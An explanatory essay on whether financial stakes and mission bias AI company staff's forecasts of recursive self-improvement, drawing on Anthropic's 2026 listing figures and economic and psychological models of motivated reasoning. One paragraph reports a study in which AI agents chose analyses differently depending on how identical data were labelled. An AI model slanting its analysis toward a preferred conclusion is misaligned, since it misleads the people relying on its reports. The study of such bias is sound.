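# Motivated reasoning about AI self-improvement at AI companies: equity, fundraising and mission

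## The question, and what AI company staff stand to gain

Motivated reasoning means unknowingly weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. It has become a worry about AI forecasts. People who work at AI companies often predict that AI systems will soon take over much of the work of building better AI systems. Many of them own equity in their company, their employers need investors' money, and a good number took the job because they believe in the company's mission. They therefore have reasons to hope the prediction is right. The question is whether that hope inflates forecasts they make in good faith.

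Nicholas Joseph, an early employee of Anthropic, is responsible for training its Claude models. In July 2026 he and some colleagues signed a petition urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development. In it, Joseph pointed out that AI was now doing work in place of people and wrote that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society". Weinberg reports the remark in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, a New York Times story about how much money Anthropic's staff have made. By the newspaper's calculation, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vests, and people who joined earlier would have more. Anthropic has not disclosed what individual employees stand to receive, so the size of Joseph's stake is unknown, but it is very likely large.

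There is no good reason to doubt that he means what he wrote, since someone trying to raise a share price would be unlikely to ask the government to slow the industry down. But a sincere forecast can still be unsound. When someone whose fortune has grown with AI says it is about to automate AI research, outsiders still have to decide how much to discount the claim, if at all.

### Bias, lying, error and inside knowledge

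A forecast is sincerely biased if the forecaster believes it but it is wrong in a predictable direction. Motivated reasoning is one cause of such bias. A researcher might also overrate AI for reasons unrelated to his financial stake, such as spending his days on the tasks AI does best.

Some notation helps distinguish sincere bias from lying, ordinary error and inside knowledge. Suppose a researcher announces that AI will do all of AI research by 2028. Let R be the date he states, B the date he privately believes, and E the date someone with no stake would infer from his evidence. If he is lying, R differs from B. If he is sincerely biased, R equals B, but B differs from E in the direction his interests favour, and other people with the same interests err in the same direction. In ordinary error, B also differs from E, but either the errors fall on both sides or people with no stake make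 the same mistake. If he knows more than outsiders, B equals E, but his E differs from theirs because he has seen unreleased models and internal measurements.

The same person can have both bias and inside knowledge, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the researcher's evidence supports 2032 but he believes 2028, while an academic who has seen none of that evidence says 2040. If 2032 turns out to be right, his bias will have made him wrong by four years, and her ignorance will have made her wrong by eight. A biased insider can therefore be the better forecaster. Proof of his bias would be a reason to move his date somewhat later, but not to adopt hers.

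Private messages or trades that contradict public statements can show that someone lied. To separate bias from inside knowledge, researchers would ideally compare people who have the same information but different stakes, or check forecasts old enough to score against what happened.

Sorting is a further complication, because people who already hold a belief choose the employer or the pay that suits it. Anthropic's early recruits are an example. According to Weinberg, the people the company most wanted in its first years were engineers and scientists who believed in a race to develop AI rapidly and responsibly in the near future. Lillian Li, an investor who met Anthropic's executives in 2023, recalled that her friends in AI research all sensed that "the next five years were going to look very different". Anthropic's sales were only about $41 million that year, so many of these people held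 this belief well before they became wealthy. If believers in rapid progress are the people who join, staff with large stakes will be more optimistic than outsiders even if owning a stake has never changed anyone's beliefs.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, which in turn produce still better ones. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the company was moving towards this. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, they argued that this trajectory leads to AI systems that design, build and train their own successors without people.

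The 80% figure is the company's own measure of code, but the conclusion is about research. Getting from one to the other depends on several things that nobody has yet measured well: how much of AI research consists of writing code, whether an AI system can choose which experiments are worth running, how much a shortage of computing power would slow those experiments, and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. A forecaster has to use judgement on these questions, and wishes can bias judgement more easily than a count of merged code. Clark is also one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and few people have a larger financial stake in the company. However, he and Favaro used the same essay to urge an industrywide pause in AI development.

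### Equity

Equity is ownership in one's employer. Staff may hold it as shares, as restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date) or as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price. Once the share price passes the exercise price, each further dollar it rises adds a dollar to the option's value. Promised equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, usually over several years of service. Together, these arrangements give staff a conflict of interest when they forecast AI progress, because they have a stake in the outcome of a judgement they are supposed to make impartially. The conflict exists whether or not it biases their forecasts.

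Anthropic is the best example of how large these stakes can be, because a company must disclose its finances before listing its shares in the United States. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The company sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. He put the company's value at the close at $1.27 trillion, whereas IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gave $1.75 trillion, which includes employees' options and restricted shares.

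Press accounts of the staff's gains mix what Anthropic disclosed with what others have worked out from it. A Reuters story, published by VCCircle as *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, carefully separates the two. The outside estimates come from CNBC, Hill, which runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, and Sacra, a private-markets research firm.

| Figure | Amount | Origin |
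|---|---|---|
| Staff on 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 (about 940 at the end of 2024) | Prospectus |
| Staff options | about 1.8 billion, average exercise price $2.91 | Prospectus |
| Other staff equity awards | over 1.1 billion | Prospectus |
| Paper gains on options on 30 September | $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested | Prospectus |
| All staff equity at $83 a share | about $232 billion, or $44 million per employee | CNBC, from share counts in the filings |
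| Staff with more than $1 million | about 5,100 | Hill's model |
| Non-founders with at least $100 million | 598 | Hill's model |
| Current and former staff with at least $1 million, vested and before tax | about 2,800 | Sacra's model |

The $232 billion is easy to check. At the offer price, the average gain per option was $80.09, or about $144 billion across 1.8 billion options, and the 1.1 billion other awards add about $91 billion. The $44 million average is a less reliable guide to what any one person holds. It divides the total by current headcount, although some holders have presumably left, and early hires have far more than recent ones. Options from 2023 and before had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30, a grant worth roughly $1 billion before exercise costs and taxes. Staff other than researchers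 and executives are also offered equity. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and told applicants that equity would be a major part of their pay on top of that.

Hill and Sacra disagree widely over how many people have become millionaires, partly because Sacra counted only vested equity. Sacra also assumed a company valuation of $1.35 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion implied by the final price. Reuters could not verify either model. Hill deals in shares like these, so it has an interest in striking numbers. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a lower CNBC count of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more.

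In judging incentives, the size of the staff's fortune matters less than how much of it still depends on the share price. Staff held roughly 2.9 billion options and other awards, so a $1 change in the share price changes the value of their holdings by about $2.9 billion, or an average of some $550,000 per current employee. On the Monday after the listing, the shares closed at $87.64, down $9.53 from the first day's close. That reduced the value of the staff's holdings by about $28 billion, or by less if they had already sold some.

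Employees could not have sold much of their stock. In most listings, a lock-up bars insiders from selling for three to six months. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and will let them sell up to another 35% after it reports its results for 2026. These terms are more generous than usual, but employees must still wait to sell more than half of their holdings, and about $46 billion of the option gains on 30 September had not yet vested. An Anthropic employee in late 2026 therefore has a lot of wealth in shares they cannot yet sell, and its value depends heavily on how investors view AI over the following year or more.

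The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company and cannot sell on the same early terms. Reuters calculated that their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*; Fore's figure of about $19.9 billion each gives a slightly lower total. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion, but Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still open, according to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. A founder who carries out the pledge in full would keep about $4 billion.

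Anthropic has also encouraged employees to donate, and it matches the shares they pledge. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter and get a one-for-one match. Mint gives these terms only in an AI-generated summary box, so they deserve some caution. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund.

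The pledges weaken the motive of personal enrichment, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, even for the shares people give away. A donor who cares where the money goes still wants the shares to be worth more. Under a three-for-one match, each pledged share sends four to charity, so a rise in the share price increases the amount going to charity by four times as much as it would without the match.

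Fewer figures are available for other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, also gives its staff equity, but it had not listed when Anthropic did, and The Korea Times described it as the industry's next major public listing. Its shares have no daily market price, so any estimate of what its staff's holdings are worth depends on what private investors last paid. Because the listing is still to come, OpenAI's staff have, if anything, more reason to hope that investors like the company's story. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Mint reports that the listing made around 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of about 22,000, or one in five, compared with Hill's estimate of 96% at Anthropic. Much of SpaceX's workforce builds rockets and satellites, so the one-in-five figure is weak evidence about its AI researchers.

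### Fundraising and mission

AI companies also need outside investors to pay for their computers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Its listing brought in $81.3 billion more, and a private placement (a sale of shares to chosen investors) another $26 billion, for a total of nearly $250 billion. The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of them sell chips or computing power that Anthropic uses, so they gain both as suppliers and as shareholders if its forecasts of demand come true.

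By the time of its listing, Anthropic had made even larger commitments, promising to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Estimates from a few weeks earlier ranged from over $600 billion to roughly $800 billion, probably because they included different contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the largest: at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business over terms that run into 2029. Many of the cloud contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the computing commitments would come to almost $90 billion a year, before salaries and other expenses.

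At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and had used up less than $10 billion of all the money it had ever raised, so the financial pressure on it comes from the years ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNBC on the day of the listing that he also hoped to borrow at some point, and lenders will want a convincing account of growth, just as shareholders did. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's Saïd Business School told Newsweek that Anthropic now has to grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

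Self-improvement is part of that account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, listed among his ten main takeaways from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. This is one commentator's one-line summary. Companies also fill prospectuses with statements of what would happen if their plans failed, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. And telling investors that the business depends on self-improvement is different from predicting when it will arrive. Still, if Mowshowitz has it right, the forecast that AI will soon build better AI has gone from an opinion held by some of Anthropic's researchers to a premise of the plan on which investors put up the money, and an employee who came to doubt it would also be doubting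 the value of his own shares.

Even so, it is not obvious why having something to gain would change what a person believes. A researcher does not raise the share price by privately expecting full automation in 2028 rather than 2032, and if he uses the forecast to decide when to sell, getting it wrong will cost him money. A purely calculating person would keep his private estimate accurate and slant only what he said in public, which would be lying. For equity or fundraising to produce sincere bias, something else must lead people to believe what they would like to be true.

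A company's mission gives staff an interest that doesn't depend on money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) must weigh what its shareholders want against a duty to develop and look after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting good. Someone who joined to help steer a technology he thinks is about to change the world has a reason to want the change to be near, because his work would matter much less if it were decades away. He would still have that reason if he gave away all his shares.

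## Models of how an incentive can change a sincere belief

In standard economic theory, owning shares can affect what an employee does but not what she privately believes, because her beliefs depend only on her evidence. Many psychologists never accepted this view, and since the 1980s some economists have built models in which holding a belief can itself benefit a person.

### Building a case for the conclusion one wants

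The classic psychological account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed the existing experiments and distinguished two goals a person can bring to a question. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person applies.

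To create an accuracy goal, experimenters gave subjects more reason to avoid errors without making any answer more attractive, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their judgements to others. These subjects relied less on first impressions, used ethnic stereotypes less when judging essays, and stuck less closely to arbitrary starting numbers when estimating probabilities. In Philip Tetlock's experiments the warning worked only if subjects heard it before they saw the evidence.

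Kunda proposed that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search their memories for support and don't notice that the search is one-sided. She and two colleagues led some subjects to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Subjects led to value introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour, and in another study they recalled them faster. But extraverts who had learned to value introversion still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

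On this account, an AI researcher with a large equity stake could not convince himself that AI will replace him next week, because he knows too much evidence against it. But he might recall an experiment that Claude finished in an afternoon more easily than one it ruined, and so predict that AI will replace him in 2028, when a balanced search of his memory would have led him to predict 2032.

Paying close attention to the evidence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues had subjects watch a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. The subjects paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and liked them better. Kunda's explanation is that the subjects wanted to know what their date was like and also wanted their date to be nice. AI company staff may likewise study AI progress more closely than anyone else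 and still lean towards the answer they hope for.

### Why the date of self-improving AI leaves so much room

If people need a respectable case for what they want to believe, motivated reasoning should distort beliefs most where such a case is easy to make. It is easier to make one about recursive self-improvement because forecasts of it are vague, concern events years away and are usually not scored for accuracy.

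Kunda cites work by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that people's tendency to rate themselves above average was stronger for traits that can be defined in several ways, and that it shrank when subjects were asked to use a specific definition. "Self-improving AI" can also be defined in several ways. It could mean that AI writes most of a company's code, which Anthropic says has already happened, that AI chooses the experiments, or that AI builds its own successor without people. Someone who wants the date to be near can use an easy definition when making the forecast and a demanding one when thinking about its consequences.

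Nobody can show in 2026 that a forecast for 2032 is wrong, and in the meantime the forecaster can treat a slow year as a delay and a good month as the start of the predicted acceleration. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue more generally, in *Mindful Economics* (2016), that people can explain away warning signs as long as the outcome they fear is not yet undeniable.

Scoring matters because it gives people more to lose from a biased estimate. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) points out that weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds give very accurate probabilities. Both have a lot to lose from bias, whereas an AI researcher who predicts a year in an interview usually loses little if he is wrong. A commenter on the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* makes a similar argument about AI safety research, where evidence seldom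 disproves people's guesses about which ideas are good. This argument is informal and has no measurements behind it, but it fits the experiments on vague traits.

This also applies to outsiders. An academic who has built a career on the limits of current AI methods can use the same vagueness to argue for a later date. The forum post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* similarly argues that everyone trying to work out how to handle strong AI is somewhat overconfident because of confirmation bias.

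### The pleasure of expecting a good outcome

Kunda explains how a wish can bias reasoning but takes the wish for granted. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a person gains something from a pleasant belief even if it turns out to be false, because she enjoys looking forward to what she expects. Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or dread that people feel now about an expected future.

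Their simplest case has two periods. An investor divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one, and in the second period she consumes whatever the investments pay. Leaving out discounting, her well-being is

W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

Here c is what she will consume and u(c) is the satisfaction it gives her. Ê is the average under her own beliefs, so the first half of the formula is her enjoyment of what she expects. E is the average under the true probabilities, so the second half is the satisfaction she gets later, on average. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that she holds the beliefs that make W largest. Optimism raises her enjoyment now but lowers what she gets later, because she acts on her beliefs and puts too much into the risky asset.

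Some optimism makes the investor better off in this model whenever the risky asset is worth holding. If she begins with accurate beliefs, she has already chosen the best portfolio, and a small move away from it barely worsens her expected results, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. But the pleasure of expecting more grows in proportion to her optimism. Her beliefs therefore become more optimistic until the harm from any further optimism would match the added pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this process as hard-wired and subconscious, and they assume that the investor cannot work out the true probabilities from her own beliefs.

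Their investor can misjudge probabilities but cannot believe in the impossible. For example, she can believe that she will win a lottery only if she has a ticket. Equity gives an employee a ticket of this kind, which employees without equity lack, at least where money is concerned.

The model also implies that investors like lottery-like assets, which usually lose a little and occasionally pay a great deal. They may buy such an asset even when its expected return is negative, because owning it lets them look forward to a large gain. Stock options in a young company are similar, since they often end up worthless and occasionally make early staff rich. The model therefore suggests that option holders are especially prone to wishful forecasts. But options are also likely to attract people who were already optimistic.

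Motivation can lead people with the same information and tastes to different beliefs. In a numerical example by Brunnermeier and Parker, the true probability of a good outcome is 75%, but at the market price 78% of investors believe it is 82% and hold the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Employees cannot easily bet against their own company, but those who turn pessimistic can leave, and those who stay will then be more optimistic than the people the company originally hired.

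Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to think harder, and so be less biased, when a mistake would do them more harm. This is somewhat reassuring about insiders, since an employee deciding whether to sell $10 million of shares has a strong reason to forecast accurately. But while a lock-up prevents her from selling, she can do little with an accurate forecast, and an overly optimistic one does her less harm.

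### An illustration with stock options

A simplified example, with hypothetical future share prices and psychological quantities, shows how these forces combine. Suppose an employee holds 100,000 options with an exercise price of $2.91, the average for Anthropic's staff. At the listing price of $83, they would have been worth about $8 million, far below the average holding. She imagines that the shares will reach $300 if self-improvement comes soon and $60 if it does not. Her options would then be worth $29.7 million if it comes soon and $5.7 million otherwise, a difference of $24 million.

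Suppose also that she ends up with the belief q that makes this expression largest:

aSq − (k/2)(q − p)²

- q is the probability she comes to assign to self-improvement arriving soon.
- p is the probability that her evidence supports, here 0.10.
- S is the money that depends on the answer, in millions of dollars, here 24.
- a is how much she enjoys, today, each million dollars that she expects, here 0.01.
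- k is how hard it is for her to hold a belief that departs from her evidence, here 2.

The term aSq is the pleasure of anticipation. The term subtracted from it is the price of self-deception, which is tiny for small departures from the evidence and grows quickly for large ones. The expression is largest where the gain from a little more optimism equals its cost, that is, where aS = k(q − p). Rearranging gives

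q = p + aS/k = 0.10 + (0.01 × 24)/2 = 0.22

Her evidence suggests a 0.10 probability of self-improvement, but she sincerely believes the probability is 0.22. The higher belief gives her 0.0288 more units of pleasure, which exceeds the 0.0144 she loses by holding it.

Brunnermeier and Parker mention a penalty on departures from reality as a possible extension of their model. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little models a similar tension between the conclusions people want and the ones that are plausible, and adds that bias spreads to connected beliefs. A voter's opinion of a favourite politician depends on how far she trusts the newspapers that report on him, so her wish to think well of him can also change her view of the newspapers. In the same way, an employee who wants self-improvement to come soon might come to distrust the tests on which AI systems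 do badly.

The parameter k matters most for AI forecasts. If the employee had to give a precise definition, commit to a date and see her score published, k might be 12 instead of 2, and q would be 0.12. Her stake would be the same, but most of the bias would disappear. The formula breaks down when the stakes are very large. With $240 million at stake, it gives q = 1.30, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A more realistic version would make each extra million matter less to someone who already has many, so a founder with a thousand times an employee's fortune might have far less than a thousand times her bias.

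Nobody has established values of a or k for AI company staff, so the 0.22 only illustrates how the formula works. In the formula, her only financial incentive to be optimistic is that she enjoys expecting to be rich. Her optimism does not make her money, because her private belief does not move the share price.

### Self-image and persuading others

Bénabou and Tirole also describe benefits of beliefs other than anticipation. People enjoy thinking well of themselves, and an AI researcher may like to see himself as someone who recognised a historic change early. Confidence helps people persevere with long and difficult projects, and people who believe their own case tend to argue it more convincingly. Bénabou and Tirole cite the biologist Robert Trivers, who suggested that humans evolved the ability to deceive themselves because it made them better at convincing others.

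Sincere belief can make people more persuasive, which matters for companies that constantly need investors and recruits. Staff who argue the company's case every week may come to believe it through self-persuasion, because they have to argue it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* objects that convincing others cannot be the main reason for motivated reasoning, since people also do it alone, as when they tell themselves that a little more of a computer game won't hurt. The objection is fair, but it concerns how motivated reasoning arose, and staff can still persuade themselves by arguing the company's case.

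One can add these benefits to the option example as a quantity b, the satisfaction the employee gets from the belief for reasons unrelated to her shares. Her belief is then q = p + (aS + b)/k. With b = 0.10, it rises from 0.22 to 0.27. If she gave away all her shares and stopped caring what they were worth, it would fall only to 0.15, still above the 0.10 that her evidence supports.

Bénabou and Tirole also describe how people protect such beliefs. Some avoid information that might contradict them. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, refuse a test that would show whether they will get it. A research manager could similarly avoid asking how many of the experiments run by AI systems had to be repeated. Others soften the bad news they receive, as when an engineer blames every failure of an AI system on his own instructions and credits every success to the system. People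 also treat their own choices as evidence. A scientist who left a secure university post for an AI company may later take the move as proof that he had good reasons for it.

A researcher who knows that he tends to forget bad news can only partly correct for it. In a simple case, good and bad news are equally likely, and he forgets half of the bad news he receives. If he remembers no bad news and is unaware of his forgetfulness, he concludes that the news was good. If he knows exactly how forgetful he is, he infers a one-in-three chance that he has forgotten bad news. This is the best estimate he can make, but when he has forgotten bad news, he still thinks the news is twice as likely to have been good as bad.

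Intelligence may not prevent motivated reasoning. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people who did best on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned better about neutral questions but were more likely to rationalise about politically charged ones, such as gun control.

### How denial spreads through an organisation

Bénabou and Tirole warn that colleagues may reinforce one person's bias instead of correcting it, and that whole firms can end up "locked in denial". Bénabou worked out when this happens in a 2013 article on groupthink. In his model, the members of a group receive bad news about a shared project, and each either faces it or puts it out of mind. Each member's payoff depends partly on what the others do. He found that one member's denial makes the others more likely to deny the news if that denial harms them, and less likely if it helps them.

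Suppose automating AI research will take ten years longer than a company planned. If an employee's colleagues accept this, the company cuts its spending and her shares keep much of their value, so she can bear to accept it too. If they ignore it and the company goes on signing contracts, accepting the news means accepting that her shares may become worthless. Their denial makes the truth more painful for her and gives her a stronger reason to deny it too. In other projects, the extra work that comes from misplaced enthusiasm still produces something valuable, so other people's denial makes the truth easier to bear.

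The model also implies that denial spreads from leaders to staff, because leaders' decisions affect staff more than the reverse. AI companies plausibly meet the condition for contagion. For example, Anthropic must pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if it doesn't use it, so managers who ignored signs of a slowdown would deepen everyone's losses. The same mechanism can also sustain realism, because each member has less reason to avoid bad news if colleagues face it promptly. Bénabou's result shows that a company could become trapped in a shared delusion, but finding out whether one has would require studying the company itself.

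### Which way each interest pushes

Equity, fundraising and mission do not all favour the same beliefs. The table applies the models to three forecasts that AI company staff often make. Its entries are inferred from the incentives, and nobody has yet confirmed them as a set.

| Forecast | Equity | Fundraising | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of self-improvement | Sooner, because faster expected growth raises the share price | Sooner, because investors want growth within a few years | Sooner, because the work matters more if the change is near |
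| Danger | Lower, because accidents, lawsuits and regulation threaten the share price | Mixed, because fear deters investors but a dangerous system also sounds powerful | Higher for AI in general, lower for the employer's own systems |
| Employer's lead | Larger, because it supports a higher price | Larger, because investors want to back the winner | Mixed, because a lead brings influence but close rivals justify hurrying |

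The mission column is based on a mission like Anthropic's, to steer a technology that its staff consider dangerous. At a company whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI, staff would have more reason to play down the danger.

Equity, fundraising and mission all favour an early date for self-improvement, so an early forecast is weak evidence of which of them, if any, produced it. Forecasts of danger are more informative, because financial interests mostly push people to predict less danger and a safety mission pushes them to predict more. When Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic warned that rapid progress might be dangerous for society, his equity gave him a reason not to believe it, so the warning is poor evidence of financial bias. It could still reflect attachment to the mission, or a correct reading of what he sees at work.

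### The problem of proof

Suppose a survey finds that AI company staff expect full automation of AI research by 2028 and academics expect it by 2040. Sorting, inside knowledge and motivated reasoning could each explain the gap, and the survey alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Kunda recounts that psychologists faced this difficulty in the 1970s, when critics explained all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. A student who blames a bad mark on the exam may be protecting his pride, or he may have done well until now and reasonably think the exam is more likely to be at fault.

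Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, stated the objection mathematically. In his model, every person with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no such motive but a different prior, who ends up with identical beliefs after any piece of evidence. (A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and revises it by the rules of probability.)

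Suppose the option holder's motive multiplies her odds of early self-improvement by about 2.54, which turns an honest probability of 0.10 into 0.22. She then sees a result that is three times as likely if self-improvement comes early as if it does not. Her probability rises to 0.46, whereas without the motive it would be 0.25. A colleague with no shares who sincerely started at 0.22 and saw the same result would also arrive at 0.46. The two will still agree after any further results they both see, so their responses to evidence cannot reveal which of them has the motive.

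Little's argument weakens much of the evidence that Bénabou and Tirole rely on. Numerate people who disagree about gun control after seeing the same data may have started with different beliefs about guns. Bénabou and Tirole also cite surveys from the housing booms of 1988 and 2003, in which 90% of homeowners expected local prices to rise over the next several years. Those owners may have believed this because they wanted to, or because they assumed that recent price rises would continue.

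Little returned to the question in 2025 with *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) cites that article for the point that when a conclusion agrees with someone's prior belief, the agreement alone is not enough to tell whether they reached it through motivated reasoning or Bayesian updating. To tell the two apart, a researcher therefore has to control the information, vary the motive, or observe the reasoning as it happens.

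In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler controlled the information that participants received. To apply his method to AI, a researcher would ask a forecaster for the year that he thinks an AI milestone is equally likely to fall before or after, say 2032. The forecaster would then receive a message that the true date is earlier or later than 2032, from a source that may or may not be truthful. He considers both messages equally likely to be true, so neither is evidence about whether the source is truthful. If he trusts the source more when the message is that the date is earlier, his prior belief about the date cannot be the reason.

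In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used realistic information and varied its order, because a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. They randomly assigned each participant a side of a ballot proposition to argue for, and randomly chose whether to reveal it before or after the participant read about the proposition. The assigned side had a larger effect on final beliefs when participants knew it before reading, which is hard to explain unless it changed how they read the evidence. The test is strong but not decisive, because order can affect memory for other reasons. In a companion experiment, telling participants which party supported a proposition had no such effect.

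Yang gave AI agents identical medical data under different labels, so that the same numbers described vaccination, alcohol or an unnamed exposure, and recorded every analysis they ran. For some agents, the label affected how long they searched and which statistical methods they chose. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, though it is not evidence about people. An AI company could apply the same idea to its staff by recording which measurements they looked at, and which they discarded, before they settled on a forecast.

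The ideal experiment on AI company staff would use a lottery to assign stakes of different sizes to people with the same access to unreleased systems, then ask for their forecasts. Sorting and private information would be equal across the groups on average, so if people with larger stakes tended to forecast earlier dates, the stake would have to be the cause. No company is likely to hand out equity this way, but an arbitrary cut-off can sometimes stand in for a lottery. If Mint's account of Anthropic's donation scheme is right, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by staff who joined before 17 May 2024, and only one for later hires. People hired that April and that June probably believed similar things about AI and have since seen the same systems, but a rise in the share price does more for the April hires' chosen charities. If the April hires now gave earlier dates, sorting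 or inside knowledge would not easily explain the difference. However, few people can have joined within a few weeks of the cut-off, so the comparison could easily miss a real bias.

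## Experiments that assign the incentive at random

Experimenters cannot randomly assign equity in an AI company, but they can randomly assign small incentives. Suppose a study gives fifty AI researchers, chosen at random, shares that gain value if AI takes over AI research early, and gives fifty others shares that gain value if it does so late. If the first group then forecasts 2029 on average and the second forecasts 2031, neither sorting nor inside knowledge can explain the gap, because random assignment makes the groups' prior beliefs and knowledge about equal.

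Random assignment may still put more optimists in one group by chance. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of four years, two groups of fifty would typically differ by about 0.8 years by chance, so a two-year gap would be unlikely to arise that way. With ten people in each group, the typical difference would be 1.8 years, and a two-year gap would be weak evidence that the incentive had an effect.

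The comparison shows how much the stakes make people's beliefs differ. It does not show which group is wrong unless there is also a group with no stake. It also depends on honest answers, so experimenters usually pay for accuracy, and people can expect to earn less if they misreport their beliefs.

### Forecasting a price one profits from

Economists call it wishful thinking when people consider something more likely only because they would be better off if it were true. Guy Mayraz (2011) tested for it in *Wishful Thinking* with 145 Oxford students. The students looked at charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price of wheat on day 100. In half the sessions, the students were "farmers", who had spent £4,000 growing wheat and would sell it at the day-100 price. In the other half, they were "bakers", who would sell bread for £16,000 and had to buy their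 wheat at the day-100 price. Farmers therefore gained from a high price and bakers from a low one.

Mayraz paid each student for one of twelve charts, drawn at random. In most sessions, students received £1 for every £1,000 of profit, up to £12, plus £4 for taking part and a bonus for accuracy. He left out students of economics, finance and business, who might have learned that past prices are a poor guide to future ones.

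The revised version of *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2013) reports an average forecast of £10,118 for farmers and £9,728 for bakers. The £390 difference would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0016), but it is only about 3% of the £4,000 to £16,000 range of possible prices. The groups also overlapped a great deal. About 63% of farmers forecast above the overall median, and a farmer made the lowest forecasts.

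The students had no side to argue, and a high wheat price did not reflect well or badly on anyone, so the motive was purely financial. Hedging would have worked against the result. A farmer who dislikes risk needs the accuracy bonus most when the wheat price is low, so she has a reason to report a lower forecast than she believes. Thirteen students admitted that they sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Without them the gap was £452, as expected if some of them were hedging.

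Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions, six of farmers and six of bakers, but counted each student as a separate case in his statistics. Anything that students in the same session shared could make the result look more certain than it is. The problem is probably minor, because the students worked at their own computers.

Mayraz also wanted to know whether people indulge in wishful thinking less when it costs them more. The model by Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people trade the pleasure of optimism against the cost of mistakes, implies that they should. Under his simplifying assumptions, it predicts the following gap between farmers and bakers:

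gap = 2A × κσ²/α

Here κ is how much a student's pay depends on the wheat price, σ² is how uncertain she is about that price, α is the size of the accuracy reward, and A is the weight that the average student puts on pleasant expectations. In a rival model of his own, a person's wishes affect her judgement before she weighs any costs. It predicts

gap = 2ψ × κσ²

where ψ measures how optimistic the average student is. The accuracy reward does not appear. If Brunnermeier and Parker are right, then, making the reward five times as large should cut the gap to a fifth.

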